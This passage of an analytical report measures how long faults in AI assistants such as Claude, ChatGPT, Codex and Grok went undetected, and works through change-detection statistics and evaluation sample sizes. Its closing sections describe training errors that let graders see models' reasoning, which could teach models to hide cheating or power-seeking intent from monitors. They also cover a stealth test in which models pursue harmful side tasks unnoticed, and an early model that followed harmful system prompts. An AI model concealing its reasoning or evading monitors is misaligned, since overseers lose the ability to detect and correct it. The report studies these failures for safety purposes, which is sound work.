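| Claude inserts Thai or Chinese characters | One | Small subset of users | 25 Aug 2025 | By 2 Sept | 2 Sept | 8 days | Good |
| Codex changes language mid-answer | One | Under 0.25% of sessions | Unknown | By 31 Oct 2025 | After 31 Oct | Unknown | Poor |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Borderline | Everyone on the default model | 24 Apr 2025 | 27 Apr | 28 Apr | About 4 days | Good |
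| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | Many | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 5 Aug 2025 | 21 to 31 Aug | 4 Sept | 30 days | Good |
| Claude drops the likeliest token | Many | Unknown | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | By 4 Sept | 12 Sept | 17 or 18 days | Good |
| ChatGPT answers from a smaller model | Many | Reportedly 3% of Pro and Thinking turns | 19 or 20 Aug 2026 | Unknown | 25 or 26 Aug | 5 to 7 days | Poor |
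| Claude Code reasons less by default | Many | Everyone who kept the default | 4 Mar 2026 | About 7 Apr | 7 Apr | 34 days | Good |
| Claude Code loses its reasoning | Many | Sessions idle for over an hour | 26 Mar 2026 | By 10 Apr | 10 Apr | 15 days | Good |
| Claude Code's replies are capped | Many | Most or all users | 16 Apr 2026 | By 20 Apr | 20 Apr | 4 days | Good |
| Codex runs programs slowly | Many | Some users' machines | 1 Oct 2025 | By 8 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan 2026 | 100 days | Good |
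| GPT-5.5 gets worse in Codex | Many | Unknown | About 14 May 2026 | About 15 May | 16 May | About 2 days | Poor |

Developers can date an ordinary outage far more exactly. OpenAI (2026) reports two periods of elevated errors on 25 July 2026, from 1:59 to 2:50 a.m. and from 4:24 to 4:58 a.m. Servers automatically log when a request fails, but not when an answer is worse than it should have been.

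The table excludes Microsoft's early Bing chatbot because no earlier version had behaved better. Including it would raise the duration of the longest obvious case from eight days to at least 84.

| Class | Cases with a duration | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious in one response | 5 | Hours to 8 days | 16 hours to about 4 days |
| Apparent only across many responses | 8 | 2 to 100 days | About 16 days |

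The median duration of the obvious faults depends on what counts as the fix in the middle case, Grok's antisemitic posts. That fault lasted 16 hours if switching off the public bot counts, or just over four days if only removing the old instructions counts. The median duration of the faint faults was therefore between 4 and 24 times that of the obvious ones.

That gap remains under some changes to the data. GPT-4o's flattery doesn't fit clearly into either class. Counting it as obvious puts the median for obvious faults between one and five days, while counting it as faint lowers the median for faint faults to 15 days. If the complaints that ChatGPT users made in July 2026 came from the same fault as those in August, the faint median rises to about 24 days. When each obvious fault is paired with each faint one, the obvious fault ended first in at least 32 of the 40 pairs, compared with about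 20 expected by chance.

Thirteen cases are still very few, and they aren't independent, because several faults shared a company or an investigation. Three of the five obvious faults were xAI's, while all the faint ones were Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so part of the gap could reflect how each company works. Comparing faults within a company avoids this problem. At OpenAI, the obvious fault lasted at most a day, and the faint ones lasted about 2, 5 to 7, and 100 days. At Anthropic, the obvious fault lasted 8 days, and the faint ones lasted 4, 15, 17 or 18, 30 and 34 days. The obvious fault ended sooner than every faint one at OpenAI and all but one at Anthropic, but each company has only one obvious fault with a known duration.

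### Cases that do not fit

The stray characters in Claude's answers lasted twice as long as the cap on Claude Code's replies. If visibility alone determined how long a problem lasted, the stray characters would have ended sooner, because anyone can spot a Thai word in an English answer, whereas Anthropic needed a broad set of tests to find the cap's 3% effect.

Grok's gibberish in August 2026 is another awkward case. In *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, McKay (2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and got a string of unrelated words, including references to planets and cheese. According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, replies often began sensibly and then became incoherent. Users had noticed by Wednesday 19 August at the latest, and the complaints didn't fade until Friday, though one vendor's blog mentions more on the following Monday.

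It is unclear whether anyone at xAI detected this fault. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, relays TechCrunch's report that xAI did not answer its questions. xAI also published no cause or fix. On Thursday, Grok's account on X called the gibberish a rare temporary glitch, told users to start a new chat, and pointed out that the status page showed no incidents. But TecnoAndroid describes that reply as the bot's own, so it doesn't prove that an employee knew about the fault.

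### Rival explanations

Six other differences between the faults could explain how long they lasted. The most useful evidence on each is a pair of cases where it and the visibility of the symptom predict different results.

The number of users affected may also matter. ChatGPT and Grok both produced word salad, which was about equally easy to see in each. ChatGPT's fault ended within a day, while Grok's lasted two to seven days. TechCrunch could not reproduce Grok's fault and thought it probably affected only a small group. OpenAI never published how many users its fault affected, but enough people saw the nonsense for the company to post a notice within hours. The two companies may simply have differed in diligence, but the misrouting of Claude requests allows a comparison within a single fault. Complaints rose sharply on the day the share of misrouted requests began to climb.

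Exposure probably explains why some obvious faults took days and others hours. It explains the gap between the classes less well, because the cap on replies and the lower reasoning default both reached a large share of Claude Code's users and still lasted 4 and 34 days.

The best pair for comparing reproducibility is the bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning, which lasted 15 days, and the cap on replies, which lasted 4. Both symptoms were faint, and both faults began while Anthropic was investigating complaints. But engineers could test the cap by deleting a line of the prompt, while the reasoning bug appeared only after an hour's pause, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online with making the fixes possible.

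A reproducible fault, such as the Codex slowdown, can still last a long time if nobody tries to reproduce it.

**Ease of rollback.** OpenAI repaired that slowdown one day after a user explained its cause. ChatGPT's nonsense output was probably harder to repair, because it came from low-level code on many servers, but it ended within a day. If ease of repair determined how long each problem lasted, the slowdown should have been the shorter of the two.

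Developers also tend to choose quick remedies, which makes repair times more similar. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They resolved 15.2% by rolling back. Developers can therefore recover quickly even from a difficult bug if they know which change to undo.

**Overlapping faults.** Anthropic has said that overlapping faults confused its investigations in both 2025 and 2026. But the 2025 misrouting ran alone for 20 days before that summer's other two bugs began, and Anthropic detected it in that time only if its investigation opened at the very start of the period it calls late August. The bug that discarded Claude Code's reasoning began while the lower default was already causing complaints, and it lasted 15 days in all. If overlap explained the difference, the misrouting should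 have been detected sooner than the reasoning bug. Overlap may have slowed diagnosis, but it can't explain the 20 days when the misrouting ran alone.

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's reasoning default for 34 days, more than twice as long as the bug from the same spring lasted. The cap on replies was also deliberate but lasted only four days. The difference is that Anthropic expected the lower default to reduce quality somewhat and the cap not to reduce it at all. When a developer has accepted a loss in advance, users have to persuade it to reverse the decision as well as report the problem.

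A later case shows why such changes distort the comparison. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in a safety document that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor, from three weeks earlier, on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Few users could notice a drop of two points, but OpenAI had measured it before anyone complained. If the company reverses the change next year, the long duration won't show how hard the errors were to detect. Leaving the lower default out of the table for the same reason reduces the median for faint symptoms only from 16 days to 15.

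Detection time may depend on how hard staff were already looking. The misrouting lasted 30 days and the cap on replies lasted 4, although both made Claude's work worse in ways that a single answer wouldn't reveal. Nobody at Anthropic was looking for a fault when the misrouting began, but engineers had been investigating complaints for over a month when the cap was introduced. The cap also reached more people, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of searching, but the decline in Codex in May 2026 fits the same pattern. It lasted about two days, and OpenAI had set up a permanent team to look for such problems after its search the previous autumn.

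That earlier search missed the Codex slowdown, however. A search helps only if it covers the faulty part.

Searching also depends partly on visibility. An obvious symptom makes staff start looking, so it is partly responsible for a quick search. The search for a faint fault usually has to begin for another reason, as it did by luck with the cap.

With thirteen cases and seven possible explanations, no statistical method could measure how much each one contributed. Exposure seems to account for most of the variation in detection time among the obvious faults, and searching and reproducibility for much of the variation among the faint ones. None of the other six explanations accounts for the gap between obvious and faint faults as well as the visibility of the symptom does.

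### Detection times in cloud services

Studies of cloud services cover far more incidents but usually sort them by who noticed first rather than by symptom. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, examined incidents at more than 300 Microsoft services during 2022. Automatic monitors caught 96.7% of them. Customer-reported incidents took on average about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, even after the researchers removed the most extreme 10% of values. About one in ten customer-reported incidents took more than 46 times the monitors' average.

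The tenfold delay matches the Azure figure in the O'Reilly chapter on incident metrics, but both figures come from Microsoft, so they may partly describe the same incidents.

Incidents that Microsoft's engineers reported took 9.96 times as long to detect as those that monitors caught, only slightly better than incidents that customers reported. Employees who have to find a fault by chance apparently aren't much faster than customers. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI likewise missed faults in their companies' coding assistants despite using them every day.

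These ratios probably exaggerate how much time a monitor would save. Monitors catch the incidents that are easy to detect automatically, such as a server returning errors, and people find the difficult ones, which would have taken longer to detect anyway. But this division also makes the figures relevant to AI assistants, because a faint decline in quality is the kind of fault that existing monitors miss and people have to find. Ganatra and colleagues found the longest detection times where a monitor, or the measurement it needed, did not exist.

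Chen and colleagues compared what happened after incidents in Microsoft's AI services were detected, but they did not publish detection times by symptom. AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for other cloud incidents. (Microsoft does not allow publication of the actual hours.) Incidents that monitors detected took less time to mitigate than those that people reported, partly because automatic alerts often included a link to repair instructions. Engineers also passed 14.3% of the human-reported AI incidents to another team, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected.

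Of the AI incidents that people reported, 6.6% turned out to be false alarms, against 11.0% of those from monitors. Someone at Microsoft had already turned these reports into incident records, so the 6.6% figure can't be applied to unscreened complaints about an assistant. The figures suggest that once a complaint has passed that first check, engineers have no good reason to trust it less than an automatic alert.

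Engineers sometimes miss or dismiss a signal they already have. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, found that when no automatic alert fired, someone connected with the team usually discovered the fault by accident or a user reported it. In one incident, engineers missed the relevant error messages among those from unrelated systems. In another, they dismissed the signal as a problem that would resolve itself. Grok users received a similar explanation in August 2026, even though their symptom was obvious.

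### Judging the symptom without knowing the outcome

Anyone who sorts these faults by visibility today already knows how long they lasted, which can influence the sorting. If the stray characters in Claude's answers had lasted two months, we might be tempted to call them subtle because a reader might blame a copying error.

GPT-4o's flattery illustrates this risk. OpenAI later wrote that it had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". Someone classifying the update on the day of its release might have put it with the faint faults, but a week later, after the screenshots, would probably have called it obvious.

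In a fairer test, the people who judge the symptoms would not know the outcomes. For each fault, researchers would collect perhaps 100 affected responses and 100 responses to similar prompts from a healthy version. They would remove product names and dates, shuffle the responses, and ask several coders whether each one came from a broken system. The fault's score would be the percentage of affected responses that coders flagged minus the percentage of healthy ones. If coders flagged 90 of the nonsense answers and 5 of the healthy ones, the score would be 85 points. If they flagged 12 misrouted answers and 10 healthy ones, it would be 2 points.

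A suspicious coder would make every fault look obvious unless the researchers subtracted the share of healthy cases that the coder also flagged. A separate group, who would not see the scores, would work out how long each fault took to detect. The researchers would compare the scores with the detection times only after both groups had finished.

Coders can probably agree well enough for this to work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two people classified symptoms independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.921, where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance. But they could see the engineers' discussions, so although the result shows that coders can be consistent, it doesn't show that they can be blind to the outcome.

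Choosing the responses would be harder. Screenshots that spread online are the most extreme examples, so a test based on them would make every fault look more obvious than it was. For a fair test, researchers would need a random sample of the affected responses, and only the developer has those. Some coders would also recognise "MechaHitler" and remember the outcome, so researchers would have to exclude either those coders or that case.

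### Faults that never enter the record

A blind test would not correct for the faults missing from the table. The table includes only faults that someone noticed and published something about, which is less likely to happen with faint, long-lasting faults.

Suppose developers cause 100 faint faults, of which 40 last 10 days, 30 last 60 days and 30 last 300 days. People find and publish half of the 10-day faults, a fifth of the 60-day faults and a tenth of the 300-day faults, because the faults that last longest are also the hardest to notice. The published record then contains 20 faults of 10 days, 6 of 60 days and 3 of 300 days. The median duration is 10 days among the published faults but 60 days among all 100. If obvious faults last one day and all of them are published, the median faint fault lasts 10 times as long as an obvious one in the published record, but 60 times as long in reality.

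Some complaints may come from such missing faults. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied any significant change to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. In a typical later complaint, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a programmer believes that the model has stopped following his instructions, but admits that his impression is subjective and that he has no solid evidence. He may have found a fault that nobody confirmed, or he may have had a run of hard tasks. The table includes neither possibility, and only an unconfirmed fault would make the true gap larger.

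Faults that developers fix quickly are missing too, because few companies write postmortems about them. OpenAI's notice *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), from April, marked the problem as resolved about two hours after the first entry and gave no symptom or cause. *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an OpenAI notice from that October, lists three affected parts of the API but also doesn't describe what went wrong.

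If most of these missing cases were obvious faults, the true median for obvious faults is shorter than the table shows and the gap is larger, whereas if most were faint, the gap is smaller. If developers in the example above had also fixed 120 faint faults within a day and published none of them, the true median for faint faults would be one day and there would be no gap.

Companies seem unlikely to have quickly and quietly fixed that many faults with subtle symptoms, given how much trouble Anthropic and OpenAI had with the ones they described. But outsiders can't rule it out while companies write only "degraded performance" in their status notices. One line in each notice describing what users saw would be enough to classify these faults correctly.

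## Why does a fainter symptom take longer to confirm?

A fainter symptom takes longer to confirm largely because people complain about an assistant even when it is working normally. A company that wants few false alarms has to wait until there are too many extra complaints to explain by chance. An obvious fault produces that many within hours, but a faint one may take months, even if someone reads every complaint.

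Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a stream of observations that follows one probability distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to notice the change as soon as possible without too many false alarms. In the paper's example, the average of random numbers rises from 0 to 0.1, while individual numbers typically vary by about 1. Nobody could see the rise in a plot, but a running score reached the alarm level 60 observations after the rise. Halving the alarm level would have caused a false alarm long before anything changed.

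### A running score for complaints

The running score comes from a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. A company could apply it to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its assistant as follows:

1. Estimate p₀, the share of ratings that are normally negative, and choose p₁, the share expected under a fault.
2. For each negative rating, add ln(p₁/p₀) to the score. For any other rating, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a small negative number.
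3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

Suppose negative ratings are normally 1% of the total and a fault would raise them to 3.45%. Each negative rating then adds 1.24 to the score, and every other rating subtracts 0.025. Over 100 normal ratings, the score falls by about 1.24 on average, so it keeps resetting to zero. Over 100 ratings during the fault, it rises by about 1.85 on average. Without the reset, months of normal service would build up a deficit that the fault would have to cancel first.

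The average gain per rating during a fault is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, between the faulty distribution and the normal one. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the formula for observations with only two possible values:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

D measures how much evidence one rating provides, on average, that something has changed. The average delay is then roughly the evidence needed divided by the evidence per rating:

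N ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here N is the number of ratings between the start of the fault and the alarm, and γ is the average number of ratings between false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that setting the threshold at ln(γ) guarantees that false alarms are at least γ ratings apart on average. Lorden (1971) proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* that when false alarms are very rare, no other method with the same limit on false alarms has a much shorter worst-case delay.

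### Two hours or three years

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 rated responses a day, of which 1% are normally negative, and accepts one false alarm a year. Its γ is then 10,000 × 365 = 3,650,000, and ln(γ) is about 15.1.

Suppose first that an obvious fault affects 5% of responses and makes half of their ratings negative. The overall negative share becomes 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%, so

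D = 0.0345 × ln(3.45) + 0.9655 × ln(0.9655/0.99) ≈ 0.0427 − 0.0242 = 0.0185

and 15.1/0.0185 is about 815 ratings, or two hours.

Suppose a faint fault raises the negative share only from 1% to 3% among the responses it affects. The table gives the same calculation for this fault at 16% and 0.8% exposure, the highest and lowest shares of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic reported for its 2025 misrouting. It also includes an obvious fault at 0.8% exposure.

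| Fault | Exposure | Negative ratings overall | D | Ratings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 5% | 3.45% | 0.0185 | 815 | 2 hours |
| Obvious | 0.8% | 1.392% | 0.00069 | 21,800 | 2.2 days |
| Faint | 16% | 1.32% | 0.00047 | 32,200 | 3.2 days |
| Faint | 0.8% | 1.016% | 0.0000013 | 11.7 million | 3.2 years |

At 0.8% exposure, making the symptom fainter lengthens the delay from about two days to about three years. The company normally gets about 100 negative ratings a day, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 10. The obvious fault adds about 39 a day, but the faint one adds fewer than two.

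When the rise in negative ratings is small, D is approximately the rise squared, divided by 2p₀(1 − p₀). Halving the exposure halves the rise, which makes the delay about four times as long. Halving the chance that the symptom draws a complaint, at the same exposure, has the same effect. The 2015 paper *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* applies the same theory to markets and also concludes that the average delay is "large for faint changes and small otherwise".

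The 3.2-year figure is unreliable, though, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are much further apart than the delay, and here they are a year apart. Even an alarm that ignored the ratings and went off at random, once a year on average, would have an average delay of one year.

A threshold of 15.1 is far stricter than this faint signal requires. Under a standard approximation that treats the score as a continuous random walk, a threshold of about 2 would still give only one false alarm a year and would cut the average delay to about three months. The same adjustment cuts the delay at 16% exposure from 3.2 days to about 1.4 days, so the fault at 0.8% exposure still takes roughly 65 times as long to detect. At the threshold of about 2, alarms would come about every three months with the fault and every twelve months without it, so an engineer who saw one could reasonably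 doubt that anything was wrong.

Allowing one false alarm every ten years instead of one a year adds ln(10), or 2.3, to the 15.1, which makes the delay by the formula only 15% longer. More ratings shorten the delay considerably. With a million ratings a day and still one false alarm a year, the formula gives about 15 days for the faint fault at 0.8% exposure. A company with a popular assistant can therefore confirm faults that a small company would probably never notice, if it collects and monitors the ratings.

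The delay can be very short when each observation is informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to signals recorded as a language model writes and estimates that each token after the start of a hallucination provides about 3.5 units of evidence. One rating in the faintest case above provides about a millionth of a unit.

### Looking in a narrower place

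The company could also detect the faint fault sooner by dividing its ratings into segments. Suppose it uses 125 equal segments, for example one for each group of servers, and one segment contains the whole 0.8% fault. That segment receives 80 ratings a day, and its share of negative ratings rises from 1% to 3%, which gives a D of 0.0132.

To keep false alarms to one a year across all 125 scores, each score can produce only one every 125 years. At 80 ratings a day, that is 80 × 365 × 125 = 3,650,000 ratings per segment, so ln(γ) is again 15.1. The delay is 15.1/0.0132, or about 1,150 ratings, which takes about two weeks. This is much shorter than three years, and also shorter than the three months with the adjusted threshold.

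Dividing ratings into segments helps only if the segments match the fault. If the company sorted its ratings by country while the fault was on one group of servers, every segment might have 0.8% exposure and only 1/125 of the data. The company would do worse than if it had not divided the ratings. OpenAI's improved feedback command for Codex was useful partly because it let engineers sort complaints by machine.

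Another way is to measure something that almost never happens in normal service. Suppose an automatic check looks for foreign script in answers to English questions, and flags 1 response in 100,000 normally and 1 in 1,000 during a fault. Then

D = 0.001 × ln(100) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999) ≈ 0.0046 − 0.0010 = 0.0036

With the same γ, the alarm goes off after about 4,200 responses. Over that many responses, a healthy model would produce about 0.04 flagged answers on average, and the faulty one about four. If the same rise of roughly 0.1 percentage points began from a baseline of 1%, confirming it would take about 315,000 responses, or 75 times as many.

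This helps explain why stray Thai characters are easier to confirm than mediocre code, even when both are rare. An automatic check can also scan every response for such characters, whereas most users never rate the answers they get.

### Testing the model on fixed tasks

A company doesn't have to wait for ratings, because it can run an evaluation on the old and new versions. But a small decline is hard to confirm this way too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. If each version gets its own independent set of tasks, the formula becomes

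n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here n is the number of tasks per version, δ is the difference to be detected, and V is the sum of the two versions' variances. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

Suppose a change lowers a coding assistant's success rate from 70% to 67%, similar to the 3% drop that Anthropic traced to its cap on Claude Code's replies. V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.431 and δ² is 0.0009, which gives about 3,760 tasks for each version.

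Public tests are usually much smaller. After the complaints about GPT-5.5 in May 2026, Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) compared runs dated 5 and 18 May on 21 tasks from one open-source project. In the later run, 18 tasks passed the project's tests, down from 19, and an AI judge considered 12 patches equivalent to the human programmer's solution, down from 14.

Stet called these results "a real directional regression", though not a broad collapse, and noted that most of its ratings of code quality had improved. The numbers are too small to show that the regression was real. The fall from 14 to 12 came from four tasks that got worse and two that got better. If nothing had changed and each of those six tasks was equally likely to get better or worse, at least four would have got worse about 34% of the time (22 of the 64 possible combinations). Even if all six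 had got worse, a fall of 29 percentage points, the result would only just have been significant at the 5% level.

The second run also probably tested the repaired service, because OpenAI had marked the Codex incident as resolved early on 17 May. Its results could suggest whether a decline remained, but not whether users had been right to complain a few days earlier.

Stet did use the same tasks for both runs, which is the best way to make a small test more informative. If each version gets different tasks, one may score lower only because its tasks were harder. Using the same tasks largely cancels out these differences in difficulty, and only the tasks where the results differ count as evidence of a change.

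Suppose the company runs both versions on the same tasks, and the new version fails 6% that the old one solved and solves 3% that the old one failed. The success rate still falls by three points, but V in the formula is now the variance of the difference on each task, 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891. The company needs about 780 tasks per version instead of 3,760. At Stet's cost of about $6.50 a task, testing both versions costs about $10,000 instead of about $49,000.

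Pairing reduces the number of questions needed more when the two versions agree more often, and not at all if they succeed and fail independently. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions when the two models' scores are moderately correlated. Pairing also requires the old version's results on the same tasks, so a company can't use it if it neither ran those tests before the change nor kept the old version available.

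Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out some of the randomness in the model's answers. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 percentage points to 7.5. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, states that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

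### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat ratings and tasks as independent, but often they are not. With the score designed for the obvious fault at 5% exposure, 13 consecutive negative ratings from one angry user would add about 16 points and set off the alarm. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, which scores each observation by how likely it was given the earlier ones. To use it, the company would have to know how its ratings depend on each other.

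Evaluations have the same problem when several questions share a source. One reading test that Miller examined has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the uncertainty about three times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A company that planned a test using those standard errors would need roughly three to six times as many tasks as it expected.

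The normal rate of complaints also changes over time, for instance when a rival releases a better model. In the faintest example, the fault raises negative ratings only from 1% to 1.016%, and a rival's release could easily cause a rise that small. Mei (2006) points out in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* that most research assumes the distribution before the change is known. Mei considers the reverse approach, which fixes an acceptable delay for a particular fault and then makes false alarms as rare as possible. A company could also keep some users on the old version for comparison, since a change in the public's mood would affect both groups.

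The company also doesn't know in advance how large the fault will be, but CUSUM needs a value for p₁. A poor guess can make the method useless. If the company designs its score to detect a rise to 3.45% but the fault raises negative ratings only to 1.32%, 100 ratings add about 1.6 points to the score and subtract about 2.5, so it keeps falling back to zero while the fault continues. One remedy Xie and colleagues describe is to use whichever fault size best fits the data so far, and another is to average over many possible sizes. Both usually take more computing, because the score can no longer be updated from its last value alone.

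If a fault doesn't affect the ratings at all, the faulty and normal distributions are identical, D is zero, and no amount of feedback is enough to detect it. For example, if a broken safety filter left people no more or less likely to complain, negative ratings would stay at 1%, and a billion ratings a day would be no more useful than ten thousand. The company would have to measure something that the fault does change, for instance by sending the filter dangerous requests in scheduled audits.

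## How long have failures without a visible symptom gone unnoticed?

Known failures without a visible symptom went unrecognised for between three days and about 20 months. As far as is known, no complaint from an ordinary user led to any of these discoveries. Most come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which disclosed their own mistakes in 2025 and 2026. Several were not regressions, because nothing had worked better before, but they are the closest evidence of how long an invisible regression could last.

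### Reasoning that graders should not have seen

Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, partly because a model that is about to cheat on a task may write that it will. During reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt at a task, called an episode. Developers who want to keep the reasoning honest don't show it to the grader.

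Suppose a coding model writes that it will pass a test by copying in the expected answer, and the grader marks it down for that. The model can raise its score by giving up the trick or by not mentioning it. If the grader can't recognise the trick from the code alone, both work equally well, so training may teach the model to hide what it is doing.

A user would see no difference, because the answers can stay the same while the reasoning becomes less candid. The browser's traffic would not reveal the problem either, although a field in it did reveal ChatGPT's misrouted requests.

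Anthropic disclosed a small error of this kind in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A technical fault had let the model's reasoning affect its reward in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. In all of those episodes, a simulated user was asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

Anthropic disclosed a much larger error on 7 April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The code that calculated rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic wrote that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might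 have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

Anthropic gave no date for the start of the larger error, but it must have begun before 6 February, because Anthropic had published the system card for Opus 4.6 by then. The company presumably had not found the error yet, since the card mentions only the small one. Anthropic kept correcting the card until 6 March, mostly to adjust benchmark scores, and its list of corrections does not include the share of exposed reasoning. Assuming Anthropic would have corrected that figure if it had known about the larger error, the error went unnoticed for at least four weeks after the card came out, plus however long it had already run in training.

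### Errors found more than once

The April discovery did not end the problem. In August, Anthropic published another risk report, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes at length. It gives these shares of episodes in which the reasoning leaked to the grader and which Anthropic then used for training:

| Model | Share first disclosed | Share in the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |
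| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | None | 0.27% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | 2.7% |

The Opus 4.6 figure rose at least twentyfold. The Mythos Preview figure fell, possibly because the April figure counts every affected episode, including any Anthropic did not train on. thezvi treats the August figures as lower bounds.

Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone before it found more. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the April disclosure, so Anthropic had probably finished most of its training by then. But the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and some of their training may have come after the April discovery. A developer that misses part of the cause of a visible fault can expect complaints, but Anthropic had no sign that its repair was incomplete.

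One possible sign appeared in February. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tells it to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic interpreted the drop as a real improvement in the model's stealth. According to thezvi, Anthropic later concluded from the same test that the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning.

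The leaks may not have contributed to the drop in Opus 4.6, since they affected only 0.2% of its episodes by the latest count. But either a training error or a more skilful model could produce the same result on this test, and Anthropic expected its models to become more skilful.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the larger error should have been easy to find. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) It estimated that a few hours of work would have revealed the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. An audit of 100 random episodes would very probably have been enough for Mythos Preview, where 8% of episodes were affected and the chance of seeing at least one was above 99.9% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). At the 0.2% that Anthropic later reported for Opus 4.6, the chance is only about 18%, so Redwood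 Research was probably too optimistic about that model, though its criticism holds for Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research also lists Opus 4, from 2025, among the cases where graders had seen a model's reasoning. It attributes this case to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to keep the reasoning separate, so the case does not count as an undetected error.

### What OpenAI's scan found

OpenAI also accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training. It found several cases by building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's own account. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had released by the time it described the error. The review does not give the dates when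 the grading began or when OpenAI found it, so the time to detection cannot be calculated.

Redwood Research had praised OpenAI in its earlier post about Anthropic for seemingly preventing this mistake. It cited an older OpenAI model, o3, whose reasoning often included open statements of intent to misbehave. That was reasonable evidence about o3, but it did not rule out an error in later training runs, and people who study this problem professionally could not see the fault from outside.

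OpenAI investigated the harm in two main ways. It compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a score for how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and that score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and got the same result.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the harm was probably small, but gave an example of what these checks could miss. The model might mention a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader might lower the score only in those. That would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 episodes in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and OpenAI's score, stayed the same.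 Redwood Research thought it plausible but unlikely, at about 3%, that the grading had suppressed this kind of admission.

OpenAI discovered the cause first and then had to check whether it had done any harm, whereas people discover an ordinary fault because of the harm it does.

### Faulty training data caught before release

Two other training errors did not reach the public, because they changed behaviour that the developer was testing. Anthropic described the first in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model followed harmful system prompts too readily. For example, when a system prompt written by testers told the model to shop for illegal drugs on the dark web, it would try. Anthropic traced much of the problem to a fine-tuning dataset that it had accidentally left out of training. After restoring the data, it considered the problem largely solved.

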